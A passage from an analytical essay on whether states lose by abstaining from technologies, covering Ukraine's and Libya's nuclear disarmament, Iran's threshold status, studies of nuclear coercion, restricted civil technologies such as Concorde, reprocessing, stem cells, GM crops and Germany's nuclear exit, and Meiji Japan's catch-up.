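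American officials assumed that Ukraine wanted the weapons to deter Russia. In a study of the Ukrainian debate, Sinovets and Budjeryn instead describe Ukraine as claiming to be the rightful owner of the weapons the Soviet Union had left on its soil, which meant it could ask for compensation for giving them up. In January 1994 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the warheads, and the United States promised money for dismantling the missiles.

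Ukraine also wanted protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States pledged to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. Kimball of the Arms Control Association points out that this was a political document rather than a treaty and had no enforcement mechanism. American diplomats called the pledges "assurances" instead of "guarantees" because they did not want to commit the United States to fight. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

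### Mearsheimer and his critics

In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep the weapons because they were "the only reliable deterrent to Russian aggression". He thought that Russia might one day try to reconquer Ukraine, that Ukraine could not defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional forces, and that no other country, including the United States, would give it a meaningful security guarantee.

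Much of this looks prescient now. Russia did invade, and the other countries that had signed the memorandum sent Ukraine weapons but no troops to fight. According to the abstract of *The case for a Ukrainian nuclear deterrent*, Mearsheimer also expected Ukraine to keep its weapons "come what may", an important error, because Ukraine began giving them up within a year.

Steven Miller, a Harvard security scholar, replied to Mearsheimer in *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He wrote that Mearsheimer's arguments seemed convincing at first sight, but he thought the weapons would make Ukraine less secure. Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of Ukraine's disarmament, has raised related objections since Russia's seizure of Crimea. *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?* (Budjeryn 2016) condemns the Russian attack but calls the usual story that Ukraine foolishly gave away its protection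 a "facile narrative". The two sides disagree on three practical questions.

Ukraine could not have fired the weapons in 1991, because authority to launch the missiles remained in Moscow, according to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute. But the launch codes were probably a temporary obstacle, since Ukraine had the missiles, the warheads and the people who maintained them. An article in War on the Rocks notes that a factory in Dnipropetrovsk had made 46 of the 176 missiles, and that a firm in Kharkiv had designed the guidance systems for the other 130. With that expertise, Ukraine could have taken direct control of part of the arsenal, though it might have needed a year or more.

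Blair estimated in 1995 that the initial cost for Ukraine to assemble a deterrent from the parts it had inherited would be fairly small. Maintaining one for decades would have been much more expensive. Old warheads need regular servicing and eventually replacement, and Ukraine had no factory for making warheads and no plant for producing the uranium or plutonium to put in them. Its economy was also collapsing, with prices rising roughly a hundredfold in 1993 alone. Pakistan and North Korea have shown that a poor country can still maintain a deterrent if its leaders want it badly enough, but the expense would have been a heavy burden on ordinary Ukrainians.

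If Ukraine had kept nuclear weapons, it would probably have faced sanctions from the countries that later helped it keep fighting Russia. The Ukrainian government was worried enough about other countries' reactions to commission a report in April 1993, *Possible Consequences of Ukraine Not Joining the Treaty*. Ukraine got about a third of its electricity from nuclear power stations that ran on Russian fuel. It also needed Western loans, and the United States had made it clear that good relations depended on disarmament. Sanctions might not have lasted, since the United States lifted most of its sanctions on India and Pakistan within a few years of their 1998 tests. But India was a much larger market than Ukraine, and India and Pakistan both became useful to the United States after September 2001.

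The greatest danger was that Russia might attack before Ukraine had control of the weapons. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared many countries' nuclear programmes with the start of armed conflicts and found that the risk of conflict rises as a state gets closer to the bomb. Its rivals have a reason to act before they lose their advantage. In Ukraine, Russian officers were still in the chain of command, and Russia regarded the warheads as its own.

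### What nobody can know about Ukraine

If Ukraine had taken control of the Soviet warheads on its territory, paid for new ones and lived through the sanctions, Russia would probably not have sent tanks towards Kyiv in February 2022, because no country has ever tried to conquer a nuclear-armed state. It is harder to judge whether nuclear weapons would have prevented the seizure of Crimea in 2014. Russian soldiers without insignia took the peninsula in a few weeks with hardly any shooting, and nuclear weapons have often failed to prevent such limited attacks. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024.

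Ukraine might also have developed differently if it had kept its nuclear weapons. Sanctions might have pushed it back towards Moscow, or a dispute over the weapons might have led to war in 1993. Historians can't settle what would have happened by looking at events after 2014, because keeping the arsenal would have changed the previous twenty years too.

Belarus and Kazakhstan offer a partial comparison with Ukraine. They also inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, gave them up and received memorandums in Budapest on the same day. Russia has invaded neither, so disarmament was not enough to cause an invasion, though Belarus stayed safe partly by remaining Russia's ally. The important difference was that Ukraine was moving towards the West and Russian leaders wanted to stop it.

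Ukraine could still defend itself with conventional forces. The political scientist Barry Posen (1994) drew up a plan for such a defence. He thought a well-organised Ukrainian army could delay an invader in the east and then hold the land west of the Dnipro against a very strong attack, but would eventually fail without fuel, weapons and ammunition from abroad. Ukraine did better than this in 2022, when it saved Kyiv and kept much of the east, and it has depended on foreign supplies as Posen expected. It has kept its independence and its government, but Russia has occupied about a fifth of the country, and hundreds of thousands of people have been killed or wounded.

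According to the American Foreign Service Association's *Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons?*, most outside experts do not firmly believe that Ukraine should have kept its arsenal. But Mearsheimer was right that the assurances were worth little, and disarming plausibly made Ukraine much more likely to be invaded. Ukraine is probably the strongest case in this history for the belief that restraint is dangerous, even though it has survived and it disarmed as part of a bargain.

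### Libya

Libya gave up much less. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had bought a bomb design and uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Many of the centrifuge parts were still in boxes when he renounced the programme in December 2003. Libya had few engineers who could run thousands of linked centrifuges, so a bomb was probably many years away.

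Gaddafi wanted an end to sanctions, and he may also have feared an invasion like the one that had just overthrown Saddam Hussein in Iraq. Sanctions ended, Western oil companies returned, and the United States restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Western governments did not promise to protect him from a revolt by his own people.

In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Muammar Gaddafi, and in March NATO aircraft began bombing his forces. North Korea's foreign ministry promptly called the 2003 deal, under which Libya had agreed to give up its nuclear weapons program, a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

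Gaddafi's government did fall, and a finished bomb might have kept NATO out. But he had no finished bomb to give up. He would have had to complete one within about seven years, under sanctions, after American and British intelligence had penetrated the network that supplied him. Israel or the United States might well have bombed the programme first. A bomb would also have been no use against rebels in Libyan towns. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad survived an uprising for years without a bomb, largely because Russia and Iran fought for him, and fell in 2024 when they could no longer do so. A foreign ally would probably have helped Gaddafi more than an unfinished centrifuge plant.

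### Do nuclear states get their way?

Four cases can't establish how much power a state loses by giving up the bomb, so political scientists have looked for patterns in larger samples. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when one state demanded that another change something and threatened to use force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

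Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other challengers 32 per cent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent, compared with 33 per cent otherwise. Nuclear weapons made no statistically significant difference after controlling for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors.

Their explanation is that a nuclear threat is hard to believe unless the country making it is fighting for survival. A state that wants a province does not want to destroy it, and a nuclear attack would turn much of the world against the attacker. They accept that nuclear weapons can be very effective for self-defence. If they are right, a state without the bomb has little reason to fear nuclear blackmail over everyday disputes, although it may still be easier to invade.

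*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) seems to contradict their conclusion. Using 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises, Kroenig found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He argues that the state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a greater risk of one and hold out longer.

The two sides have criticised each other's evidence. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) objected that some of his opponents' results imply that militarily weak states are better at coercion, which he finds absurd. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85 per cent of the crises in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat at all. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages in the Congo. The database records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat,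 although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, also found that Kroenig's result disappears under other reasonable ways of classifying and modelling the cases.

A harder problem for both studies is that governments know roughly who has nuclear weapons before a crisis begins, so a state that expects to lose may give way quietly and no threat appears in the data. Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that the crises left in the data are mostly between well-matched opponents, and that nobody could have predicted the outcomes of these crises from the size of the opponents' arsenals. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this by estimating together how likely a state was to make a threat and how likely the threat was to work, and their result barely changed.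 But only ten of the successful threats in their data came from nuclear states, so classifying a few cases differently could matter a lot.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's comparison is more useful than Kroenig's to a state deciding whether to forgo nuclear weapons, because Kroenig's main sample consists of states that already have them. Neither study measures how often an abstaining state suffers an invasion that a bomb would have prevented.

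### Influence without a bomb

A state can also keep the ability to make a nuclear weapon without building one. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann identified 33 countries that have at some time had plants for the hardest step towards a bomb, enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Such a state can threaten to build nuclear weapons if attacked, and can leave its enemies unsure whether it already has them.

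Fuhrmann measured the effect by comparing how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations before and after one of them acquired this capacity. His data covered 1946 to 2010, and he used pairs in which neither state had acquired it as a comparison group. If the state that acquired it was not racing for a bomb, the rivals' positions moved 8 to 12 per cent closer together over at least the next six years. If it was racing, they moved 10 to 32 per cent further apart. Restrained states also had fewer international crises, while those that seemed determined to build a weapon ran a significant risk of a preventive attack.

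Votes at the United Nations are an indirect measure of safety. Governments also choose whether to build enrichment plants, and improving relations may make it easier to build them. Still, the results suggest that a state can keep some of the benefits of the bomb if it convinces its rivals that it does not intend to build one.

### Iran on the threshold

Iran is the most important recent test of this idea. Eric Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) reports that by October 2023, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb within weeks. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran's leaders had not decided to build one. In 2024, Iranian officials began openly threatening to build one if Israel attacked important targets.

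The threats did not protect Iran. Israel struck its air defences and missile factories in 2024. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and senior commanders, and the United States joined in by bombing the underground enrichment plants. In February 2026 Israel and the United States began a larger campaign to bring down Iran's government.

Brewer, a former American intelligence official, thinks that Iran arguably met Fuhrmann's conditions for success. It could make the material for a bomb, had a great deal at stake, and had made no clear decision to build one. In his view the strategy failed because Iran's programme was advanced enough to alarm its enemies but still so vulnerable that they were tempted to attack it. Israel had also weakened Iran's allies and air defences, and its intelligence was so good that it could expect to notice an attempt to build a bomb in time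 to stop it.

This is weaker evidence against Fuhrmann's theory than Brewer suggests. Under the theory, a state must reassure its rivals for this kind of deterrence to work, and Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what power stations need, while its scientists quietly worked on problems relevant to a weapon. But if a state has to look harmless to be safe, its enemies may doubt that it would ever carry out the threat, so such deterrence works only in a narrow range of conditions.

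Iran had not given up the bomb as Sweden had, so the attacks are poor evidence that full restraint is dangerous. They show that a hostile state can be in great danger when it is close to having a weapon but does not have one. Some would-be nuclear powers may respond by staying further from a weapon, and others by building one in secret. The Soufan Center's *Unraveling the Regime?* (2025) argued that the June strikes had given Iran a reason to build a weapon. Nobody outside Iran can be sure what it has decided. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that international inspectors still could not verify what had happened to Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium. Iran has also kept inspectors out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

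### Europe and East Asia in 2026

American allies have been watching Ukraine and Iran and wondering how far they can still rely on the United States. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and include European partners, among them Sweden, in its nuclear exercises. Most European governments would rather share in French or British protection than build a bomb, which would mean leaving the NPT.

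In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) thinks that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are well placed to gain from their latent capacity. All three can make the material for a bomb, and few people suspect them of building one. But an article in Asia Times warns that Japan and South Korea may be close enough to a weapon to alarm their neighbours but not close enough to deter them. Unlike Iran, however, both host American troops, so an attack on their nuclear plants would risk war with the United States.

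South Korea fits Fuhrmann's conditions less well than Japan does. It has no enrichment plant, though the United States agreed in late 2025 to support steps towards one for civilian use. In polls, about three-quarters of South Koreans say they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, which will make it hard for any government in Seoul to persuade China and North Korea that a plant is only for making electricity.

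## Civil technologies restricted since 1970: forecasts and measured costs

When a rich democracy restricts a civil technology, opponents usually predict publicly what the country will lose. Researchers can now check those predictions against what happened for five restrictions since 1970. In each case, rivals carried on with the technology.

### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963 Pan Am, the leading American international airline, took options on six Concordes, the supersonic airliners planned by Britain and France. The next day, according to HistoryNet, President John F. Kennedy promised that the government would help American companies build a better one. Supporters feared that Soviet or European domination of the market would damage American prestige and the balance of payments, according to *Advice and Dissent*, by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel. Invention & Technology's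 *Going Nowhere Fast* reports a forecast of up to 50,000 jobs if American industry won the race. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected airlines to buy about 500 of the planes by 1990.

Kennedy's proposal for a supersonic transport (SST) used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had itself concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST program". By 1971 many voters also objected to the noise and the possible damage to the ozone layer. Unions and the aerospace industry lobbied hard for the plane, but in March, after backing it for ten years, the House of Representatives "stunningly reversed", as Time's *Showdown on the SST* put it. The Senate also voted against the plane, by 51 to 46. Two years later the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land.

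Britain and France went ahead with Concorde. Its development cost more than £1 billion, compared with a 1962 estimate of £150 million to £170 million. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 of the planes, but Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973, and only the British and French national airlines ever bought any. Each received seven, and the last flights were in 2003. The Soviet Tu-144 did worse, making 55 passenger flights in 1977 and 1978 before Aeroflot withdrew it from passenger service.

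Most of the jobs Boeing lost around Seattle had gone before Congress voted to end the American supersonic airliner programme, for which Boeing was to build the plane. The company's workforce there fell from about 100,000 in 1967 to under 40,000 in April 1971, only weeks after the vote. National Security Journal links the programme's end to more than 60,000 layoffs at Boeing, but National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* points to a general slump in civil aviation, which fits the timing better.

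Boeing then dominated the market for large airliners for three decades, helped by the subsonic 747. In 2003 Airbus, a European company, delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time, all of them subsonic. Concorde did give European engineers experience with cross-border projects and electronic flight controls, both of which later helped Airbus, but they could have learned much of this from a commercially successful plane.

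The 1973 rule also made Concorde less valuable, because the plane could not fly at full speed between New York and Los Angeles. A state with a large market can therefore reduce what its rivals gain from a technology it gives up. Concorde would probably have struggled anyway, because it carried only about 100 passengers and used a lot of fuel, and oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban and replace it with noise limits. A few months earlier the American company Boom had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound without a boom audible on the ground. A noise limit in 1973 might have encouraged companies to work on quieter designs sooner, so the ban may have caused losses that nobody has measured. But no rival took over the market, and more than fifty years after the vote no country has a supersonic airliner in service.

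### Reprocessing nuclear fuel

Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate and turn into new fuel. A government can also use the plutonium in a bomb, as India did in 1974. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States. He hoped other countries would also reconsider reprocessing, but said he would not impose the policy on Japan, France, Britain or West Germany.

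The nuclear industry thought Carter was giving up technology the United States would need for its future energy supply. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission had projected that nuclear power would supply more than half of American electricity by 2000. The industry expected that many reactors to make uranium scarce and expensive. Countries would then need breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume, and reprocessing plants to extract it. A country without them would have to buy the technology from France or Japan.

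The actual share in 2000 was about 20 per cent, and uranium stayed cheap. The countries that carried on had very mixed results.

| Country | Project | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| France | La Hague reprocessing plants | Still running; recycled plutonium fuel provides about a tenth of French nuclear electricity |
| France | Superphénix breeder | Produced less than a tenth of its potential output; government announced its closure in 1997 |
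| Britain | Thorp reprocessing plant | Opened in 1994 and closed in 2018, after missing its early targets |
| Britain | Sellafield plutonium fuel plant | Designed to make 120 tonnes a year; made about 14 tonnes in ten years |
| Japan | Rokkasho reprocessing plant | Due in 1997; in 2024 its owner postponed completion for the 27th time |
| Japan | Monju breeder | Ran for about 250 days in 22 years; government decided to scrap it in 2016 |

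La Hague shows that a well-run reprocessing plant can work for decades and win foreign customers. Russia has also run two large breeder reactors with some success. But in 2003 Matthew Bunn and colleagues at Harvard calculated that reprocessing would break even only if uranium cost about $360 a kilogram, when it cost less than $40. Britain ended up with some 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, and in January 2025 its government decided to put the material into a stable form and bury it.

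President Ronald Reagan lifted the American ban on commercial reprocessing in 1981, but no company built a commercial plant. The US industry most likely stayed out because it expected to lose money. Supporters of reprocessing say that investors feared another president would restore the ban. That fear was reasonable, but it can't explain why British and German utilities lost interest too.

In May 2025 Trump signed executive orders directing the Department of Energy to plan for reprocessing and to offer surplus weapons plutonium to companies as fuel. That September the reactor company Oklo announced a $1.68 billion fuel-recycling centre in Tennessee. If newer reactors create real demand for recycled fuel, the United States will have missed out on some experience during its long pause in reprocessing, but for most of the period since 1977 the pause kept it out of a bad investment.

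### Embryonic stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Extracting the cells destroyed the embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to lines that already existed. Scientists could still make and study new lines with private or state money.

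Many scientists expected the United States to fall behind in embryonic stem cell research. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* quotes Fred Gage, a researcher at the Salk Institute in San Diego, as saying he was limiting his work on the cells. Researchers who used private money had to raise it and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Meanwhile, Britain, Israel, Singapore and South Korea allowed and supported the research.

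Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to measure the damage. To estimate how American stem cell research would have developed without the policy, they compared it with a similar field that the policy did not affect. They chose RNA interference, a way of turning off genes. Researchers in the United States had pioneered both fields in 1998, and few laboratories could move between them.

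Researchers counted the yearly citations to 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. Scientists normally cite the work they build on, so citations roughly track follow-up research. If the American share of citations had fallen equally in both fields, the cause would probably have been the general spread of science to other countries. A larger fall for stem cells points to a cause specific to that field, such as the policy.

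American follow-up research on the stem cells was 35 to 40 per cent lower than the comparison predicted. The shortfall was about 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and averaged 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The top 25 American universities recovered almost completely because they could raise private money, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

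The policy probably did not cause the whole fall. The measured fall was already about 51 per cent in 2001, but Bush announced the limits only in August, and most papers published that year must have come from earlier work. Furman and colleagues accept that uncertainty before the announcement may have discouraged researchers. The new administration had put stem cell grants on hold, but even that came rather late to explain papers from early 2001. With only 16 starting papers, a few unusual ones could also affect the result.

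Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted publications instead and found no significant overall effect on American research. The table shows each group's share of papers on stem cells (1999–2010) and RNA interference (1998–2010).

| Authors' countries | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
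|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with strict rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so the worst American years came when the field was tiny and hardly affect the total for the decade. State governments then filled much of the gap, providing $250 million for the research in 2007 alone, and scientists in California wrote 30 per cent of the American papers.

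Countries with strict rules did much worse. Germany and Japan each had about half the share in embryonic stem cell research that they had in other stem cell research. Yet in 2006 a Japanese scientist, Shinya Yamanaka, found a way to turn ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones. He and Thomson's group each did the same with human cells the next year. Japan therefore led the way to a substitute for embryonic stem cells, which made the restriction matter less. President Barack Obama lifted the American limits in March 2009.

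### Genetically modified crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between 1998 and 2004. It has approved many since then for import as food or animal feed, but its farmers grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. More than half of the member states have used a 2015 law to forbid growing it. Farmers elsewhere, mainly in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, plant more than 200 million hectares of GM crops.

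In 2002 the European Commission warned that Europe would have to live with the results of biotechnology developed by others if it did not develop its own. For plant research, this soon came true. Applications for field trials fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2002. In a 2003 survey for the Commission, 61 per cent of the private companies that replied said they had cancelled GM research projects. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops for the European market.

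Restrictions on GM crops cost farmers less than they cost laboratories. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim produced the best-known estimate of the crops' effects in 2014 by combining the results of 147 studies. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, and reduced pesticide use by 37 per cent. But the gains were much larger in developing countries, where farmers had fewer other ways to control pests. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign that the crops had made average American yields of maize, soybeans or cotton rise faster than before.

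European farmers would therefore have gained something, but probably less than 22 per cent. Julian Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that growing GM crops wherever they were useful would raise farmers' margins in the EU by €443 million to €929 million a year. Even the higher figure was less than 0.3 per cent of the value of EU farm output. The estimate leaves out any better crops that European laboratories might have developed if they had stayed in business.

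Trade did not suffer much either. In 2024 the EU exported about €64 billion more in food and farm products than it imported. Much of this surplus came from wine, cheese and other processed food, which depend little on the yield of European maize. The EU also imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year to feed its livestock, and most of it is GM, although European farmers may not grow GM soy themselves.

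Foreign ownership also makes the loss of research harder to assess. In 2018 the German company Bayer bought Monsanto, the American firm that had led the GM seed business, for about $63 billion. Some of the profits from GM seeds now go to Bayer, but most of the skilled jobs are in Missouri.

Europe's restrictions on GM crops may have done the most harm outside Europe. Several African governments held back GM crops partly because they feared losing European customers, and in 2002 Zambia refused GM food aid during a famine. An estimate of what European states lost will miss this harm, which doesn't bear on whether giving up a technology dooms a state but matters a lot in judging whether the policy was wise.

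The EU has since begun to relax its rules on gene-edited plants, whose own DNA scientists have altered at chosen points. In 2018 its highest court ruled that these plants fall under the GM law, but in December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to treat many of them like conventional plants, subject to formal approval by both. The deal keeps strict rules for plants with foreign genes and for edited plants that tolerate herbicides. It would take effect two years after becoming law, nearly a decade after the court's ruling.

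### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from 17 nuclear reactors in early 2011. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan that March, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government closed eight of them at once and set closing dates for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023. France kept its reactors, and China built dozens of new ones.

Opponents of the nuclear phase-out predicted power shortages and expensive electricity. The economists' forecasts collected in *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) were more moderate. One was for wholesale prices to rise by 4 to 12 per cent by 2020, and another was for a rise of €4 to €9 per megawatt-hour by 2030.

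Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) give the most thorough accounting in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a model on hourly records of demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output, then used it to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures of 2011 to 2017. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the missing nuclear power. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* reports that wholesale prices rose by about 4 per cent in these estimates, at the bottom of the forecast range, and that this cost consumers $1.6 billion a year.

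The far larger cost came from air pollution, which the public argument about prices and blackouts mostly missed. Burning coal releases fine particles and other pollutants that cause heart and lung disease. According to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, which accounted for $8.7 billion of a total cost of about $12 billion a year. The published version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year but still attributed most of it to air pollution.

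The totals depend heavily on the value assigned to a life, which works out at about $8 million in the earlier version. Closing the reactors also removed the risk of a serious accident and reduced the amount of new waste. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that a government would have to greatly overestimate the accident risk for the benefits of closure to exceed the costs. Someone who gives extra weight to a small chance of disaster could still disagree.

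Others dispute the damage to the climate. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* (2020) argues that the exit sped up investment in wind and solar power so much that it did not raise carbon emissions overall. Loiacono and colleagues tested this by building a "synthetic Germany", an average of other European countries with nuclear power, weighted to match Germany's emissions before 2011. Czechia made up about half of it and the Netherlands nearly a third. Germany's actual fossil-fuel emissions were clearly higher than the synthetic ones until 2017, but the gap had almost closed by 2023.

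This is good evidence that Germany caught up with its neighbours, but it doesn't show that the exit stopped causing harm. Germany built far more wind and solar power than the comparison countries did. If it had built the same amount and kept its reactors, it could have closed more coal plants and brought its emissions well below theirs. The exit did no harm only if Germany would have built much less renewable power with its reactors still running. That may be partly true, but nobody has shown that the effect was large enough. The study also measures only carbon dioxide, so it doesn't change the estimate of deaths.

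Estimates of the deaths caused by Germany's nuclear phase-out vary widely. A 2025 preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, puts the total since 2011 at 5,800 avoidable deaths. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the campaign group WePlanet, puts it at 19,200. The Norwegian engineer Jan Emblemsvåg claimed that Germany could have saved about €600 billion by keeping its reactors instead of expanding renewable energy. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues point out in *Critical response to the scientific article* that he counted much of the money twice, because he added together what the owners of wind and solar plants spent and the subsidies that helped pay for it.

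The predicted shortages did not come after Germany closed its last nuclear reactors. The Conversation's *Why Germany ditched nuclear before coal* notes that coal's share of generation was 25 per cent in March 2023, the month before the closures, and 24 per cent a year later. The share from renewable sources rose from 53 to 60 per cent, and prices fell.

A more serious danger had appeared in 2022, when Russia cut off most of its gas exports to Germany. Germany had shut three working reactors only weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, and it had to bring coal plants back into use. The reactors would have helped, but they could not have replaced the gas used to heat homes and supply the chemical industry. In the same year, maintenance and corrosion shut down about half of France's reactors at the worst point. France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over forty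 years, and some of those imports came from Germany.

German leaders now mostly regret the country's exit from nuclear power. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called it "a serious strategic mistake" in January 2026 (Nuclear Engineering International, *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout*). Two months later, he said that it could not be undone (Brussels Signal, *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout 'irreversible' but experts disagree*, 2026). His economy minister, Katherina Reiche, told an energy conference that Germany needed cheaper power to keep its industry (World Nuclear News, *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*).

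They have a good case that the policy was a mistake. Even the lower estimates imply hundreds of early deaths a year to avoid an accident that would probably never have happened. But the exit posed little threat to the state, because it cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the German economy.

### Were these technologies too unimportant to count?

Someone who believes that restraint dooms states can object that none of these technologies was decisive for national power. Closing its reactors was not going to expose Germany to conquest, and Concorde was not going to help another country defeat the United States.

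Governments restricted civil uses of these technologies and left the military ones alone. The US Air Force kept flying supersonic fighters and bombers after 1971, and the Department of Energy kept separating plutonium for warheads after 1977. A democracy is also more likely to restrict a technology when its leaders think the country can do without it. These five cases are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a state that gave up a technology its army or most of its economy depended on.

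These technologies look unimportant now partly because of hindsight. Many people at the time thought the stakes were much higher. Kennedy treated the supersonic airliner as a test of American leadership, and the French, British and Japanese governments spent billions on breeder reactors because they expected to need them for energy security. Forecasters were most wrong when they assumed that a technology would succeed because rivals were investing in it. Rivals can make the same mistake, and they may invest partly because they fear each other.

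The warnings about research were more accurate. European plant biotechnology shrank and moved abroad, and American stem cell research fell behind for several years. These forecasters could observe what scientists and companies were already doing, so they did not have to guess whether a product would sell twenty years later. Some expected the damage to spread further or last longer than it did. Scientists found other funding, and customers could still buy products that their own country did not make.

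Governments still have no reliable way to recognise a decisive technology in advance. Congress had argued about the airliner for ten years before the vote. Eight months after it, in November 1971, Intel began to advertise the first commercial microprocessor, which very few politicians had heard of. A long American ban on microprocessors would have done far more damage to the economy and the armed forces than the loss of the airliner did.

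## How states catch up after abstaining

The fourth step of the belief is that an abstaining state cannot catch up in time. Japan is the best test of this because it was far behind when American steamships arrived in 1853, yet defeated a European great power 52 years later.

### Japan after 1853

The shogunate was too weak to refuse the Western powers, so it signed what the Japanese came to call the unequal treaties. The 1858 treaties opened more ports and put foreigners in Japan under the courts of their own consuls. An 1866 agreement limited most import duties to about 5 per cent.

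The shogunate began rearming quickly, but at first with muskets that rifles were already making obsolete. According to Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, it planned in 1855 to make 10,000 muskets, and its gunsmiths had produced 8,000 by 1861. Most copied a Dutch design from 1845. Hoya cites a test in which twenty men fired ten shots each at a large target 400 yards away. They hit it 9 times with muskets and 105 times with rifles.

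Japanese smiths could not make the newest breech-loading rifles, so the lords imported them. In 1865 the Satsuma domain, in the far south-west, held a contest between old and new guns. A matchlock master and his best pupils mostly missed a metal target at 200 yards, and their few hits left only faint marks. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loader hit the target with every shot, and his bullets went halfway into the metal.

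Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns through the port of Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. Satsuma and its allies overthrew the shogunate and set up a new government in the name of the emperor Meiji. The civil war ended in 1869, after about 8,000 deaths, and the government introduced conscription in 1873.

Japan's new rulers bought ships and machines abroad and hired people who knew how to use them. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) describe this effort in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*. The government brought in some 2,400 foreigners as instructors and advisers, who cost about 2 per cent of its budget in 1876. It could afford them because of a land tax it introduced in 1873. By 1884 Japan was raising about eight times as much tax per person as China.

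### Putting the industrial revolution into Japanese

Foreign instructors could teach only a few people directly. Everyone else needed books, and according to Juhász and colleagues, 84 per cent of all technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Translators into Japanese also lacked words for railways, telegraphs and the like. The shogunate had founded an Institute of Barbarian Books in the 1850s to write dictionaries, and its staff built new terms from Chinese characters that educated people already knew, such as "electric message" for telegraph.

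Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, because a competitor could paraphrase them. The government therefore did most of the translating, and it employed at least 74 per cent of the technical translators Juhász and colleagues could identify. The table shows how much changed.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Western technical books translated since 1500 | 8 (by 1860) | 608 (by 1900) |
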